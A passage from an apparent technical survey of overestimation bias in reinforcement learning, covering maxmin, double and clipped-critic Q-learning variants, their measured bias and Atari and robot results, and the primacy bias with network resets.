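$$r+\gamma\Big[\max_b\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}Q_i(s',b)-\sqrt\rho\Big].$$

The margin √ρ is the same for every action, so it doesn't change which one the agent picks. A constant margin lowers every value by γ√ρ/(1−γ) in a task that never ends, which leaves the policy unchanged, but it penalizes continuing in a task that can end. The estimates converge to Q\* if ρ shrinks to zero. Schmitt-Förster and Sutter also show that, under certain conditions, a learning rate N times that of Q-learning gives the same long-run mean squared error. Weng and colleagues' advice to double the rate for two tables follows the same pattern.

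### Maxmin Q-learning

Lan and colleagues' method takes the lowest of N estimates for each action and then the highest of these minima:

$$r+\gamma\max_b\min_{i}Q_i(s',b).$$

If two tables list deep water at 10 and 0 and both list near water at 4, the minima are 0 and 4, so the target uses the larger, 4. A high estimate for an action affects the target only if every table has a high estimate for that action. To keep the tables' errors nearly independent, the agent stores recent experience in a replay buffer. At each step, it updates one randomly chosen table with a random sample from this buffer.

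With one table, this is Q-learning. Lan and colleagues calculated how the bias changes with N when all m actions have the same true value and the errors are independent and uniform between −e and e. A single error exceeds x with probability y = (e−x)/(2e), so the lowest of N errors exceeds x with probability y^N. All m minima are below x with probability (1−y^N)^m. Averaging over this distribution gives a bias in the target of

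$$\gamma e\,(1-2t),\qquad t=\int_0^1(1-y^N)^m\,dy=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\frac{j}{j+1/N}.$$

For N = 1, this is Thrun and Schwartz's formula. As N grows, the bias approaches −γe. The table gives the bias before discounting, for e = 1:

| Tables | 2 actions | 10 actions | 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.33 | +0.82 | +0.98 |
| 2 | −0.07 | +0.46 | +0.82 |
| 4 | −0.42 | −0.004 | +0.43 |
| 8 | −0.67 | −0.40 | −0.06 |

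Using four tables almost eliminates the bias when ten actions are equally good, but causes a large underestimate when only two are. An agent normally uses the same number of tables in every state, even though the number of competitive actions varies.

The figures assume that e stays the same as N increases. If the tables share a fixed amount of data, e grows with the square root of N. This magnifies the bias without changing its sign. The minimum for a single action then has a variance of

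$$\frac{12N^2}{(N+1)^2(N+2)}$$

times that of one table trained on all the data. The factor is 1.33 for two tables and falls below 1 only at eight. By the bias formula, eight tables are unbiased only with about 158 equally good actions. With shared data, maxmin Q-learning can therefore be unbiased and less noisy than Q-learning at the same time, but only in states with very many good actions.

Lan and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to Q\* under the usual conditions on learning rates and visits. Their proof requires the rule that combines the tables to return the ordinary maximum when all tables agree, and to change its result by at most x when every entry changes by at most x. Maxmin, averaged and ensemble Q-learning meet both requirements. Double Q-learning violates the second, because a tiny change in one table can switch the chosen action, and the other table may give the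 new action a very different value. Maxmin Q-learning therefore has only one stable solution in the noisy two-state problem where double Q-learning could get stuck, though that solution may still be biased.

### When overestimation helps

Lan and colleagues also tested whether less bias means better learning. In their variant of Sutton and Barto's example, going right still gives a reward of 0, and going left leads to a state with eight actions that each give μ plus noise between −1 and 1. They ran it with μ = 0.1, which makes left the better choice, and with μ = −0.1, which makes right better. The agents explored 10% of the time and used a learning rate of 0.01, and the results are averages over 5,000 runs.

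With μ = −0.1, every method learned to go right. Double Q-learning was fastest, followed by maxmin Q-learning with many tables. With μ = 0.1, Q-learning found the best policy fastest and maxmin Q-learning moved towards that policy, but double Q-learning settled on a worse one.

The eight actions are equally good, so the double estimator would be unbiased if its two tables held independent, evenly gathered data. The undervaluation must therefore come from how the agent learns. Its estimates start near 0 and rise slowly, and once left looks worse than right, the agent goes left in only 5% of episodes. Overestimation counteracts this by making the agent return to the noisy state, where it receives more rewards and learns that left is better. If the noisy state is bad, overestimation makes the agent waste episodes there.

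An unbiased target therefore need not lead to the fastest learning or the best policy. Selective sampling pushes estimates down, and some upward bias can offset this. But overestimation is a crude substitute for an exploration bonus, because whether it helps here depends on the sign of μ, which the agent is still trying to learn. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* reports a related trade-off. With artificial noise in the next state's values, using a maximum in the target gave faster learning than averaging over the policy's actions, but the resulting estimates settled above the true values.

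Controlling the bias was more clearly useful in noisier tasks. Lan and colleagues added noise to the reward of −1 per step in Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. At low noise, all the methods did about equally well. When the noise had a standard deviation of 50, Q-learning and averaged Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps, and some double Q-learning runs still needed more than 400 steps after many episodes. Maxmin Q-learning was much more stable.

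### Softening the maximum

Another approach keeps one table and replaces the maximum with an average that favours high estimates. The softmax and mellowmax operators are

$$\sum_a\frac{e^{kQ(s',a)}}{\sum_b e^{kQ(s',b)}}\,Q(s',a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1k\ln\Big(\frac1m\sum_a e^{kQ(s',a)}\Big).$$

Both approach the plain average when k is near 0 and the maximum when k is large. The log-sum-exp operator, which *Two-Step Q-Learning* also lists, is mellowmax without the factor 1/m. Its result is never below the maximum, so it adds to overestimation.

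After one catch in each place at the fishing ground, the softmax with k = 0.1 averages 5.13, close to the true 5, while the maximum averages 7. But once the agent's estimates reach the true values of 5 for deep water and 4 for near water, the softmax gives 4.5 instead of 5. This error is permanent if k is fixed, because the worse action always keeps some weight, so k has to grow as the agent gathers data. The softmax can also magnify differences between two value tables, so repeated backups may not converge to a single solution. Kavosh Asadi and Michael Littman proposed mellowmax in 2017 to avoid this problem.

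D'Eramo, Restelli and Nuara (2016), in *Estimating Maximum Expected Value through Gaussian Approximation*, weight each action's average by the estimated probability that the action is best, treating the averages as normally distributed. If ten deep catches have averaged 5, deep water has about a 73% chance of being better than near water's 4, so the estimate is about 4.7. The estimate approaches 5 as the catches accumulate, and the method has no setting to adjust.

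### Shortlisting actions

Action intersection double Q-learning, by Li, Tan and colleagues, changes how the two tables divide the work. Table A shortlists its K best actions, and table B supplies the highest value on that list:

$$r+\gamma\max_{a\in \mathrm{top}_K(Q_A)}Q_B(s',a).$$

With K = 1, this is double Q-learning. With K equal to the number of actions, table B takes an ordinary maximum.

The researchers tested how bias grows with the number of actions in a task with one state that always leads back to itself. Every action had normally distributed rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, so every action value was 0. The discount factor was 0.95. The table gives the highest estimate at the end of learning, averaged over 1,000 runs:

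| Method | 20 actions | 40 actions | 60 actions | 80 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted double Q-learning | 28.9 | 42.5 | 48.9 | 51.6 |
| Q-learning | 24.6 | 32.8 | 36.7 | 39.6 |
| Averaged Q-learning | 17.4 | 21.5 | 23.6 | 24.6 |
| Maxmin Q-learning | 4.5 | 8.5 | 10.8 | 12.2 |
| Double Q-learning | −27.4 | −40.2 | −48.9 | −53.5 |

The new method came much closer to zero with a suitable K, reaching −2.4 for 40 actions (K = 4) and −0.6 for 80 actions (K = 6). For 40 actions, K = 4 also stayed closest to zero as the standard deviation of the rewards varied from 5 to 20. This makes sense because the shortlist depends on the order of the estimates, not their size.

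The comparison favours the new method, however, because Li, Tan and colleagues tried seven values of K but limited the competing methods to two tables. By Lan and colleagues' formula, maxmin Q-learning would need about five tables to be unbiased with 20 equally good actions, and about seven with 80. Ensemble bootstrapped Q-learning with two tables is the same as double Q-learning, and the two had almost identical results.

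Double Q-learning produces large negative values even though all the actions are equally good, probably because of how the agent chooses actions. It uses both tables together, so it soon retries an action that looks good in both and corrects its estimates, but it rarely retries one that looks good in A and bad in B. The update may therefore use A to pick an action that B undervalues, and the loop multiplies the error by up to 20. Random exploration does little to prevent this, since only about 200 of the first 10,000 steps are random.

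Neural-network versions of the methods played six simple video games with action sets enlarged 20- or 40-fold. With the best K for each game, the new method outscored every competitor, for example by 8.60 to 5.61 in Asterix. But the best K ranged from 2 to 8, and with K = 2 the new method's score in Asterix fell to 0.98. The ordinary deep Q-network came second in Asterix, ahead of the double and maxmin versions, so the methods with less overestimation did not always play better.

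### Learning without a maximum

QV-learning drops the maximum altogether. The agent learns a value V(s) for each state alongside its action values, an approach that *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference* (2025) describes as far less common than learning action values alone. After each step, the agent moves both V(s) and Q(s,a) towards the same target:

$$r+\gamma V(s').$$

*Towards unbiased action value estimation in reinforcement learning* (Xue, Kudenko and Khosla, 2026) combined this with a replay buffer and tested it on Sutton and Barto's example, with 20 and then 100 actions in state B. Q-learning went left far too often. Double Q-learning soon corrected the mistake, while QV-learning avoided it from the start. QV-learning also did about as well with 100 actions as with 20, because it uses all rewards in B to estimate a single value, so adding actions does not make that value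 noisier.

QV-learning also learned faster than Q-learning when every action in B gave a reward of exactly −0.1. With estimates starting at 0, Q-learning's target for going left stays at 0 until the agent has tried every action in B. QV-learning's target uses V(B), which becomes negative after a single visit.

These examples suit QV-learning because all the actions in B are equally good, so averaging over them loses nothing. At the fishing ground, an agent that has divided its time equally between deep and near water values the state at 4.5 instead of 5. Like the double Q-learning agent, it would then prefer dock work paying 3.4 to sailing. V(s) depends on the actions the agent has taken, including those chosen by older policies if it uses a replay buffer. Poor early choices can therefore make a good state look bad and keep the agent away from it.

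QV-learning also did well where actions differed. In van Hasselt's three-by-three grid, it was the only method tested that reached the best policy, within about 4,000 steps. Its action values were still far from correct, and the gap between V and Q had not closed. Xue and colleagues attribute both problems to the falling learning rate. Their convergence proof assumes that the gap goes to zero, an assumption they support only with experiments.

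A neural version of the method, with two action-value networks, was tested on ten Atari games. Over a million steps, it clearly beat all the other methods in five games and was comparable to the best in the rest. When 20 actions that did nothing were added, the ordinary deep Q-network got much worse in eight games, while the new method's performance fell by at most 20% in three games and stayed the same in the others.

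### What has to be set in advance

| Method | Memory beyond one table | Setting | What the best setting depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-corrected | Average and variance of each action's reward | None | The formula assumes equally good actions |
| Weighted double | A second table | c | Size of the rewards, gaps between actions |
| Self-correcting | The previous value of each entry | β | Noise, gaps between actions |
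| Averaged, ensemble bootstrapped | N−1 tables | N | Noise, amount of data |
| Maxmin | N−1 tables | N | Number of good actions, value of exploring noisy states |
| Robust averaging | N−1 tables | N, and how ρ shrinks | The bias at each stage of learning |
| Softmax, mellowmax | None | k | Size of the rewards, amount of data |
| Action intersection | A second table | K | Number of good actions, the task |
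| QV-learning | One value per state | None | Accuracy depends on past behaviour |

Zhu and Rigotti count no extra memory for their method, but the agent needs each entry's previous value to apply the formula.

Nobody can know the best value for a method's setting before training, because it depends on the gaps between true action values or on how useful exploration will be. N in maxmin Q-learning and K in action intersection are the easiest to guess, since the number of actions is a rough guide and the scale of the rewards matters little. Researchers try several values and keep the best. Lan and colleagues tested two to nine networks in each of their video games. In two games, fewer networks learned faster but ended with lower scores, so the best number also depended on how long training would last.

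## Overestimation in neural networks and the methods used against it

Most of the theory behind these methods assumes that action values are stored in a table, with a separate entry for each action in each state. An Atari game has far too many possible screens for such a table, so the deep Q-network (DQN) computes action values with a neural network of about 1.5 million parameters. Each update changes the estimates for many states at once, which spreads errors from one state to another.

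### Errors that more visits do not remove

Suppose the fishing boat's network can't tell calm days from rough ones. Deep water is worth 5 on calm days and 3 on rough days, nine days in ten are calm, and near water is always worth 4. The best single estimate for deep water is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8. The agent therefore fishes in deep water even on rough days, when its estimate is 0.8 more than the best action is worth and 1.8 more than deep water is worth. More catches wouldn't correct this error, because the average over all days would still be 4.8. A real network can usually tell such states apart to some degree, which reduces the error but may not eliminate it.

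DQN uses two devices to keep training stable. A replay buffer stores the agent's last million steps, and every four steps the agent draws 32 of them at random for an update, so it uses each experience about eight times. A target network, with parameters θ⁻, is a copy of the main network that the agent refreshes only every 10,000 steps. The target is

$$r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b;\theta^-).$$

The targets stay fixed between copies of the network, so an inflated estimate can't immediately raise its own target. But the next copy carries the error into the new targets, which still use the maximum over the estimated values.

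### Double DQN on Atari

In 2015, van Hasselt and colleagues tested whether overestimation matters at this scale. Atari games seemed a favourable case for Q-learning, because the games are deterministic and the network is flexible. At regular intervals during training, the researchers let the agent play for 125,000 steps and averaged the highest action value it estimated in each state it visited. They compared this average with the discounted rewards earned by the agent's best learned policy, so the "true" value in this comparison is the value of that policy, not Q\*. By this measure, DQN overestimated in all 49 games tested.

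Their remedy, Double DQN, changes only the target:

$$r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\arg\max_b Q(s',b;\theta);\theta^-\big).$$

The main network picks the next action and the target network estimates its value, so the agent doesn't have to train a second network. In the table, a score of 0% matches random play and 100% matches a human tester. In the longer test, the agents started from positions a human expert had reached.

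| Test on 49 games | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, median | 93.5% | 114.7% | – |
| 5 minutes, mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | – |
| 30 minutes, human starts, median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| 30 minutes, human starts, mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

The tuned version copied the network less often, but it also explored less and had a slightly different output layer, so its extra gain doesn't come from lower bias alone.

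The clearest evidence that overestimation does harm came from Asterix and Wizard of Wor, where DQN's scores fell as its value estimates grew enormously. Double DQN learned much more steadily in both games. However, DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating the value of its own policy. In the five-minute test, Double DQN scored lower than DQN in 18 of the 49 games, including Atlantis, where it scored 321% to DQN's 452%.

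### A second estimate that is almost the first

The two networks in Double DQN are much less independent than the double estimator requires. The target network is a copy of the online network that is at most 2,500 updates old, out of 12.5 million in a full training run. Between copies, the agent replaces only about 1% of the replay buffer, so both networks have learned from nearly the same data. Immediately after each copy, the networks are identical and the target is the same as in ordinary Q-learning.

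Suppose one network chooses the action and a second estimates its value, all actions are equally good, and the two networks' errors are normally distributed with equal spread and correlation ρ. The second network's error for the chosen action then averages ρ times the first network's highest error. With ten actions and a standard deviation of 1, the bias is 1.54 for a single network, 1.39 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.77 at ρ = 0.5. A slightly outdated copy of a network shares most of its older errors, so using one removes little of the bias that has built up over a long time, although it helps against errors introduced by the latest updates.

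Swapping the two networks' roles in Double DQN, so that the target network picked the action and the main network estimated its value, made training less stable than with either DQN or standard Double DQN.

### Deep Double Q-learning

A closer match to the original algorithm came a decade later. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, since revised, trained two value functions, each of which uses the other in its target. With a minus sign marking the delayed copies, the targets of their Deep Double Q-learning are

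$$y_1=r+\gamma\,Q_2^-\big(s',\arg\max_b Q_1^-(s',b)\big),\qquad y_2=r+\gamma\,Q_1^-\big(s',\arg\max_b Q_2^-(s',b)\big).$$

In the standard version, the two functions share all hidden layers of one network and differ only in their output layers, called heads. The agent updates both at the same time, each with its own random batch of 32 experiences from a common buffer. It does this every eight steps instead of every four, so it processes as many samples in total as Double DQN. It chooses actions using the average of the two functions.

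Both functions start with identical parameters and become different because they learn from different batches. Starting with identical parameters can help, since in three games, two fully separate networks with a shorter copying interval did worse when they started with different parameters.

Deep Double Q-learning had a higher average score over the whole of training than Double DQN in 47 of 57 Atari games. The comparison used five runs of 50 million steps per game. At each step, the simulator repeated the previous action instead of the agent's chosen one with probability 0.25, which made the games stochastic. Deep Double Q-learning's interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores so that a few extreme games don't dominate, was 31% higher than Double DQN's.

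Overestimation was measured by subtracting the discounted rewards that a nearly greedy agent earned from the values it had predicted. Double DQN overestimated the value of its current policy in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored nothing. Deep Double Q-learning still overestimated, but by less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games.

Sharing layers turned out to be a large source of the remaining bias:

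| Version | Hidden layers | Estimates compared with the current policy's value | Interquartile mean against Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | All shared | Usually too high | +31% |
| Partly shared | Some shared | Lower, often too low | +32% |
| Two networks | None shared | Lowest, often too low | +23% |

The version with two networks is the most faithful to tabular double Q-learning and has the lowest estimates, but also the smallest gain. The averages hide large differences between games:

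| Game | Double DQN | Two heads | Two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 9,060 | 10,496 | 99,211 |
| Name This Game | 5,810 | 7,619 | 14,972 |
| Phoenix | 6,246 | 14,372 | 5,085 |
| Venture | 629 | 1,160 | 0 |
| H.E.R.O. | 27,156 | 18,282 | 13,596 |

Even when the two functions draw separate batches from a common buffer, they end up training on mostly the same data. At these rates, each function draws an experience about four times before it leaves the buffer, so roughly 96% of experiences eventually train both. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore tried two half-sized buffers and put each experience into only one of them, chosen at random. On 11 games, this brought the two-headed version's overestimation closer to zero but slightly lowered its score. The version with two networks underestimated even more than before and played much worse, possibly because each network had to generalize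 from less data.

The lower update frequency could also have explained the results, because errors build up less over fewer updates. The researchers doubled the frequency so that each function received as many updates as Double DQN's single network. The new method still overestimated less than Double DQN, but its score fell. Running Double DQN at the lower frequency made little difference to its score. The improvement therefore depends on both the second function and the slower updates. Lower bias may not account for all of it, since averaging two functions makes the agent's choices less noisy, and training two heads may improve the layers they share.

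### The lower of two critics

A robot's action is a set of continuous quantities, such as the force at each joint, so the agent can't list all actions and compare their values to find the highest. Actor-critic methods train an actor network, which outputs an action, and a critic network, which estimates its value. The agent adjusts the actor to produce actions with higher estimated values. This gradual maximization leads the actor towards actions whose values the critic overestimates.

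Scott Fujimoto, Herke van Hoof and David Meger addressed this with an algorithm called TD3, in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018). Its clipped double Q-learning trains two critics towards one common target:

$$r+\gamma\min_{i=1,2}Q_i^-(s',a'),$$

where a′ is the actor's choice in the next state, with a little noise added. Unlike in double Q-learning, neither critic selects an action, and both learn from the same batches. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), another widely used algorithm, takes the same minimum.

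In TD3's experiments, taking the minimum of two critics' estimates reduced overestimation more than actor-critic versions of double Q-learning and Double DQN. *ADDQ* also found that single, double and adaptive estimators performed far worse on simulated robots than the clipped estimator, which takes this minimum. But TD3 also updates its actor less often and smooths its targets. Any one of the three changes usually made little difference by itself, while combinations did much better.

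If the two critics' errors are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the minimum of their estimates is 0.56 too low on average. If the errors have correlation ρ, the average shortfall is 0.56 × √(1−ρ), which is only 0.18 at ρ = 0.9. Taking the minimum therefore corrects in proportion to how much the critics disagree, and it corrects nothing if both overestimate an action by the same amount. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) similarly splits the error of a group of critics into a systematic bias and noise that averages zero. Disagreement among the critics reveals the noise but not a bias they all share.

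The minimum of two critics' values equals their mean minus their standard deviation. Values of 10 and 6, for example, have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. Later methods multiply the standard deviation by an adjustable factor β, which sets how pessimistic the target is. A β of 0 gives the mean, and −1 gives the higher of the two values.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends the pessimism of taking the minimum estimate by arguing that an underestimate may slow improvement, while an overestimate draws the actor towards actions that only seem good. However, an agent that undervalues a good action may also stop trying it.

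### Random subsets and truncated returns

Randomized Ensembled Double Q-learning (REDQ), from 2021, trains a larger group of critics and takes the minimum over a small random subset for each target. With five critics and subsets of two, there are ten possible pairs. The lowest estimate is the minimum in four pairs, the second lowest in three, the third in two and the fourth in one, while the highest is never used. Averaged over many updates, the target is about as pessimistic as with two critics but less noisy, because it uses four estimates instead of one. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) compared five critics with two, always sampling two, in an agent that also plans with a learned model. Both versions worked fairly well, and five critics did slightly better on the harder tasks of making a simulated dog run and a humanoid walk.

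Truncated Quantile Critics (TQC), from 2020, uses several critics that each predict the whole distribution of future returns instead of just the average. The agent pools their predictions and discards the highest ones before computing the target. Changing the fraction it discards gives finer control over how pessimistic the target is than choosing between one critic and two.

The spread of the predictions mostly reflects the critics' errors in a deterministic task, but in a stochastic task it also includes the randomness of the returns. Truncation discards high samples whether they come from error or chance. If two critics predict the distribution of returns from deep water perfectly, with ten samples each, then ten of the 20 samples are 10 and ten are 0. Discarding the top quarter removes five of the tens and lowers the average from 5 to 3.33. The target for sailing then averages 0.9 × 0.8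 × 3.33 = 2.4 instead of 3.6, so the agent stays at the dock for a reward of 3. More data would not correct this, because the predictions were already right.

Truncation can still be worthwhile despite its drawbacks. In *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) trained critics to predict both the distribution of returns and how the return changes with the action. Their method took ten samples from each of two critics and discarded the top 25%. They tested it on simulated robots, with and without added randomness. In one noisy setting, they multiplied everything the agent observed by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, redrawn each episode. In another, they added random noise to positions and velocities.

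Removing the truncation made performance substantially worse. Removing the minimum over two critics from MAGE, a related method without distributions, also hurt performance, and the researchers had seen average values diverge quickly without it. They do not separate noisy from noise-free tasks when discussing the ablation, so it is unclear whether chance outcomes make the correction more or less useful. A correction was probably especially important in this setting because the agents made ten critic updates for every real step, using transitions from a learned model, which gave an inflated estimate many chances to feed back into itself.

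### Teams of agents

Maximization bias becomes more severe when several agents act together, because the maximum is over all combinations of their actions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, give an upper limit for N agents with A actions each, assuming that the errors for different combinations are independent and normal with standard deviation σ:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2N\ln A}.$$

With ten actions per agent, the limit is 2.1σ for one agent and 6.8σ for ten. It grows only with the square root of the number of agents, although the number of action combinations rises from ten to ten billion.

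QSIM modifies algorithms such as QMIX, which combines the agents' individual values into a team value so that each agent can find its part of the best combination of actions by itself. QSIM starts from that combination and considers every alternative in which only one agent changes its action. With ten agents and ten actions each, this gives 100 candidates. QSIM's target is a weighted average of the candidates' values.

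The weights depend on how similar each changed action is to the original one. To measure this, QSIM trains a network to predict what the agents will observe next, and compares the network's internal descriptions of the two actions. For instance, attacks on two neighbouring enemies have similar effects and get similar weights. An average can't exceed the highest value in it, so QSIM's target is never above the greedy one. But the target stays too low even when all the estimates are correct, unless the alternatives are equally good. A softmax with a fixed setting has the same problem.

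Li, Zhang and colleagues tested QSIM on eight combat scenarios from the game StarCraft, with five runs each. Adding it to QMIX raised the median win rate in all eight, from 97.9% to 99.4% in an easy scenario and from 38.3% to 75.6% in a very hard one. In the other very hard scenario, it raised the rate from 15.0% to 57.1%, though a different method reached 65.6%. QSIM's estimates were also closer to the returns the team actually earned. Weighting all candidates equally still beat QMIX but did less well than weighting them by similarity. Both averages lower the target, so this difference suggests that the choice of values to average matters as well as how far the target falls.

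### Does less bias cause the better scores?

The comparison between DQN and Double DQN is good evidence that changing the target improves play, since the main test kept all other settings the same. It's weaker evidence that lower bias is the reason. Deep Double Q-learning's variants separate the effect on bias from the effect on play more clearly. Going from two heads to two networks lowered the estimates, and scores fell a little. Going to two buffers lowered the estimates further, and scores fell a lot. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that reducing overestimation doesn't necessarily improve performance, because the same changes also affect how well the networks learn.

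Experiments that change only how the critics are combined lead to a similar conclusion. *Exploiting Estimation Bias in Clipped Double Q-Learning for Continous Control Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ran TD3 with the minimum, the mean and the maximum of its two critics, and none was best in every task. *panda-gym* (2021) found that on tasks with a simulated robot arm, removing the minimum either made no difference or improved results. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) replaced SAC's minimum with the mean or the maximum. This reduced underestimation and helped agents with small actor networks, which sometimes outperformed agents that used the minimum and a normal-sized actor.

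Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test, in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*. They built 64 versions of SAC by combining three kinds of remedy, and ran each ten times on 14 simulated robot tasks. The first kind makes the critics' values more pessimistic, as taking their minimum does. The second constrains the network, for example with layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard size. The third keeps the network able to learn, for example by periodically resetting it.

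Layer normalization reduced overestimation of the current policy's value more than the methods designed for that purpose, probably because it keeps the signals reaching the output layer within a fixed range. The critic then can't assign an extreme value to an unfamiliar action unless its output weights are large. Adding a pessimistic target often worsened the performance of agents that already had such a constraint or used resets.

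Two of the pessimistic methods tested adjust β during training. The first estimates the critics' error and tries to cancel it, while the second tries several levels of pessimism and uses more often those that earn more reward. The first was the least reliable of all, and the second did well on one of the two benchmarks. If bias itself were the main obstacle, one would expect the first to do better than the second.

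Yet across all the runs, on both benchmarks, overestimation correlated more strongly with low returns than any other measure did. The exception was a pair of difficult tasks with a simulated dog, where the size of the critic's gradients predicted returns better. Nauman and colleagues suggest that overestimation predicts performance well only after more basic learning problems have been solved. The correlation doesn't show that overestimation causes low returns, because poor learning may cause both.

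The type of task also matters. The minimum helped in walking and running tasks but did considerable harm in robot-arm tasks, which agrees with the results from *panda-gym*. Layer normalization also worked much better in walking and running tasks than in robot-arm tasks. These differences help reconcile the findings with those of Debes and Tuytelaars, who studied mostly walking and running and list no normalization for their critics. But neither benchmark in the 2024 study has much randomness beyond the starting position, so the case for dropping the minimum is weakest where rewards and transitions depend on chance.

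Later work has built on network constraints. Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, 2024) combined larger, strongly constrained critics with optimistic exploration and outperformed the leading methods across 40 tasks. They attribute this to the constraints, which let the agent benefit from larger critics.

*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) describes a case in which normalization controlled the values but greatly reduced reward in many runs. The researchers trained SAC on a two-legged walking task, with 32 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the critic used layer normalization. An automatic check for runaway value growth flagged 17 of the ordinary runs and none of the normalized ones. But in the 15 pairs without a flag, the normalized agents earned only about a third as much reward as the ordinary ones. Even if the 17 flagged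 runs had earned nothing, the ordinary agents would have averaged 15/32, or 47%, of what their unflagged runs earned. That is still more than a third, so the normalized agents would have a higher overall average only if they earned more in the flagged pairs than in the others.

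## How early experience marks a neural network

Training a neural network too hard on an agent's first experiences can impair its later learning, even if the later data are good. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) named this effect the primacy bias, after the human tendency to give too much weight to the first facts in a sequence. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to language models, where the early experience is pre-training and the mechanism is different.

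The risk depends on the replay ratio, the number of updates per step in the environment. DQN makes one update every four steps. Many newer agents make several per step, or even dozens, to learn more from each experience. If the buffer keeps everything and the agent draws from it uniformly, a transition stored at step i has an expected number of uses by step T of about

$$B\,R\,\ln(T/i),$$

where B is the batch size and R the replay ratio. With batches of 256 and one update per step, an agent uses a transition from step 1,000 about 1,770 times in a million steps, but one from step 500,000 only about 177 times.

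### Over-training on a hundred data points

Nikishin and colleagues first tested an extreme case, in which a SAC agent had to learn to make a simulated four-legged robot run. The agent collected 100 data points, made 100,000 updates on them, and then trained normally, with one update per step. After almost a million further steps, it still hadn't recovered. Penalizing large weights made almost no difference at any of the eleven strengths they tried.

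Nobody trains agents this way in practice, but on the same task an agent with nine updates per step also performed poorly. The researchers gave its stored data to a fresh copy of the agent, whose returns quickly rose to nearly the best possible. The failing agent had therefore collected adequate data but could not learn from it. This differs from giving up on a good action after an unlucky start, which leaves the agent without the data it needs.

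The fresh network also had an easier start than the original network, whose first updates used little data, because it began training with a large and varied buffer.

### Resets

The same reasoning suggests a remedy: replacing some or all of the network's parameters with new random ones at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Performance drops sharply after each reset but usually recovers within thousands of steps. Emptying the buffer as well forces the agent to learn almost from scratch.

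Nikishin and colleagues tested resets on three agents, choosing the best replay ratio and target length for each version. The interquartile mean rose from 501 to 656 for SAC, and from 569 to 762 for DrQ, which learns control from images. For SPR, an Atari agent, it rose from 0.38 to 0.48 on a scale where 1 is human performance. The benefit for SAC depended heavily on the replay ratio:

| Updates per step | SAC without resets | SAC with resets |
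|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

These scores are interquartile means over ten control tasks, with a maximum of 1,000. Resets seem to lower the score at one update per step, though the confidence intervals overlap. At 32 updates per step, resets more than double the score.

Starting from the same random parameters each time worked just as well as drawing new ones, so the damage must have come from training rather than from unlucky original parameters.

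### What the damage might be

Nikishin and colleagues defined the primacy bias broadly enough to cover several kinds of damage:

- **Overfitting to early samples.** The network fits the stored data well but gives poor values elsewhere, and this early fit distorts what it learns later.
- **Loss of plasticity.** The network becomes less able to fit new targets of any kind. Common signs are units that have stopped responding and features that have become nearly redundant.
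- **Value divergence.** The estimates grow far beyond any possible return, and the agent can't rank its actions sensibly until they come down.

Resets can repair all of these, so their success doesn't show which one is the cause. Nauman and colleagues found that resets also reduced overestimation more than methods designed for that purpose.

### Runaway values on familiar data

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, examined the network's internals during over-training. Their SAC agent collected 1,000 random samples in a task where a simulated finger spins an object. It then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before resuming normal training.

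The value estimates started at a reasonable level and then grew enormously, even for the state-action pairs in the buffer. Overfitting alone would have produced accurate values for those pairs. Rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so no policy can earn a discounted sum above 100. The estimates therefore exceeded Q\* as well as the current policy's value.

The more an agent was over-trained, the longer it took to begin improving, but many runs eventually learned. In some runs, the values suddenly fell from very high to very low, and the network's features lost much of their variety. Some of these runs recovered as new data arrived, while others got stuck. Extreme values may therefore cause a loss of plasticity, which would make the two explanations parts of one process.

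Hussing and colleagues suspect that the growth in value estimates begins with actions missing from the replay buffer. The actor may pick missing actions that the critic overvalues, and those inflated values then enter the training targets. When the researchers kept the actor close to stored actions during over-training, the values still grew, but much less.

The optimizer seems to amplify the error. Adam, the usual choice, combines momentum with a step size scaled by the recent size of the gradients. In a version with smoother activation functions, replacing Adam with gradient descent with momentum almost eliminated the error's growth. RMSProp, which keeps the scaling but drops the momentum, made the growth worse. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

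The divergence occurred even though SAC already takes the lower of two critics' values, so maximization bias is at most part of the explanation.

### Limiting the length of the features

A critic's last layer computes its value from a list of numbers, the features φ(s,a), which the earlier layers produce. Hussing and colleagues divided these features by their length:

$$Q(s,a)=w\cdot\frac{\phi(s,a)}{\lVert\phi(s,a)\rVert},\qquad\text{so}\qquad |Q(s,a)|\le\lVert w\rVert .$$

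The weights w of the last layer now set the scale of all values. An unfamiliar action can change the direction of the features but not their length, so its value can't exceed the length of w. The values can still grow to fit the data, because w can grow.

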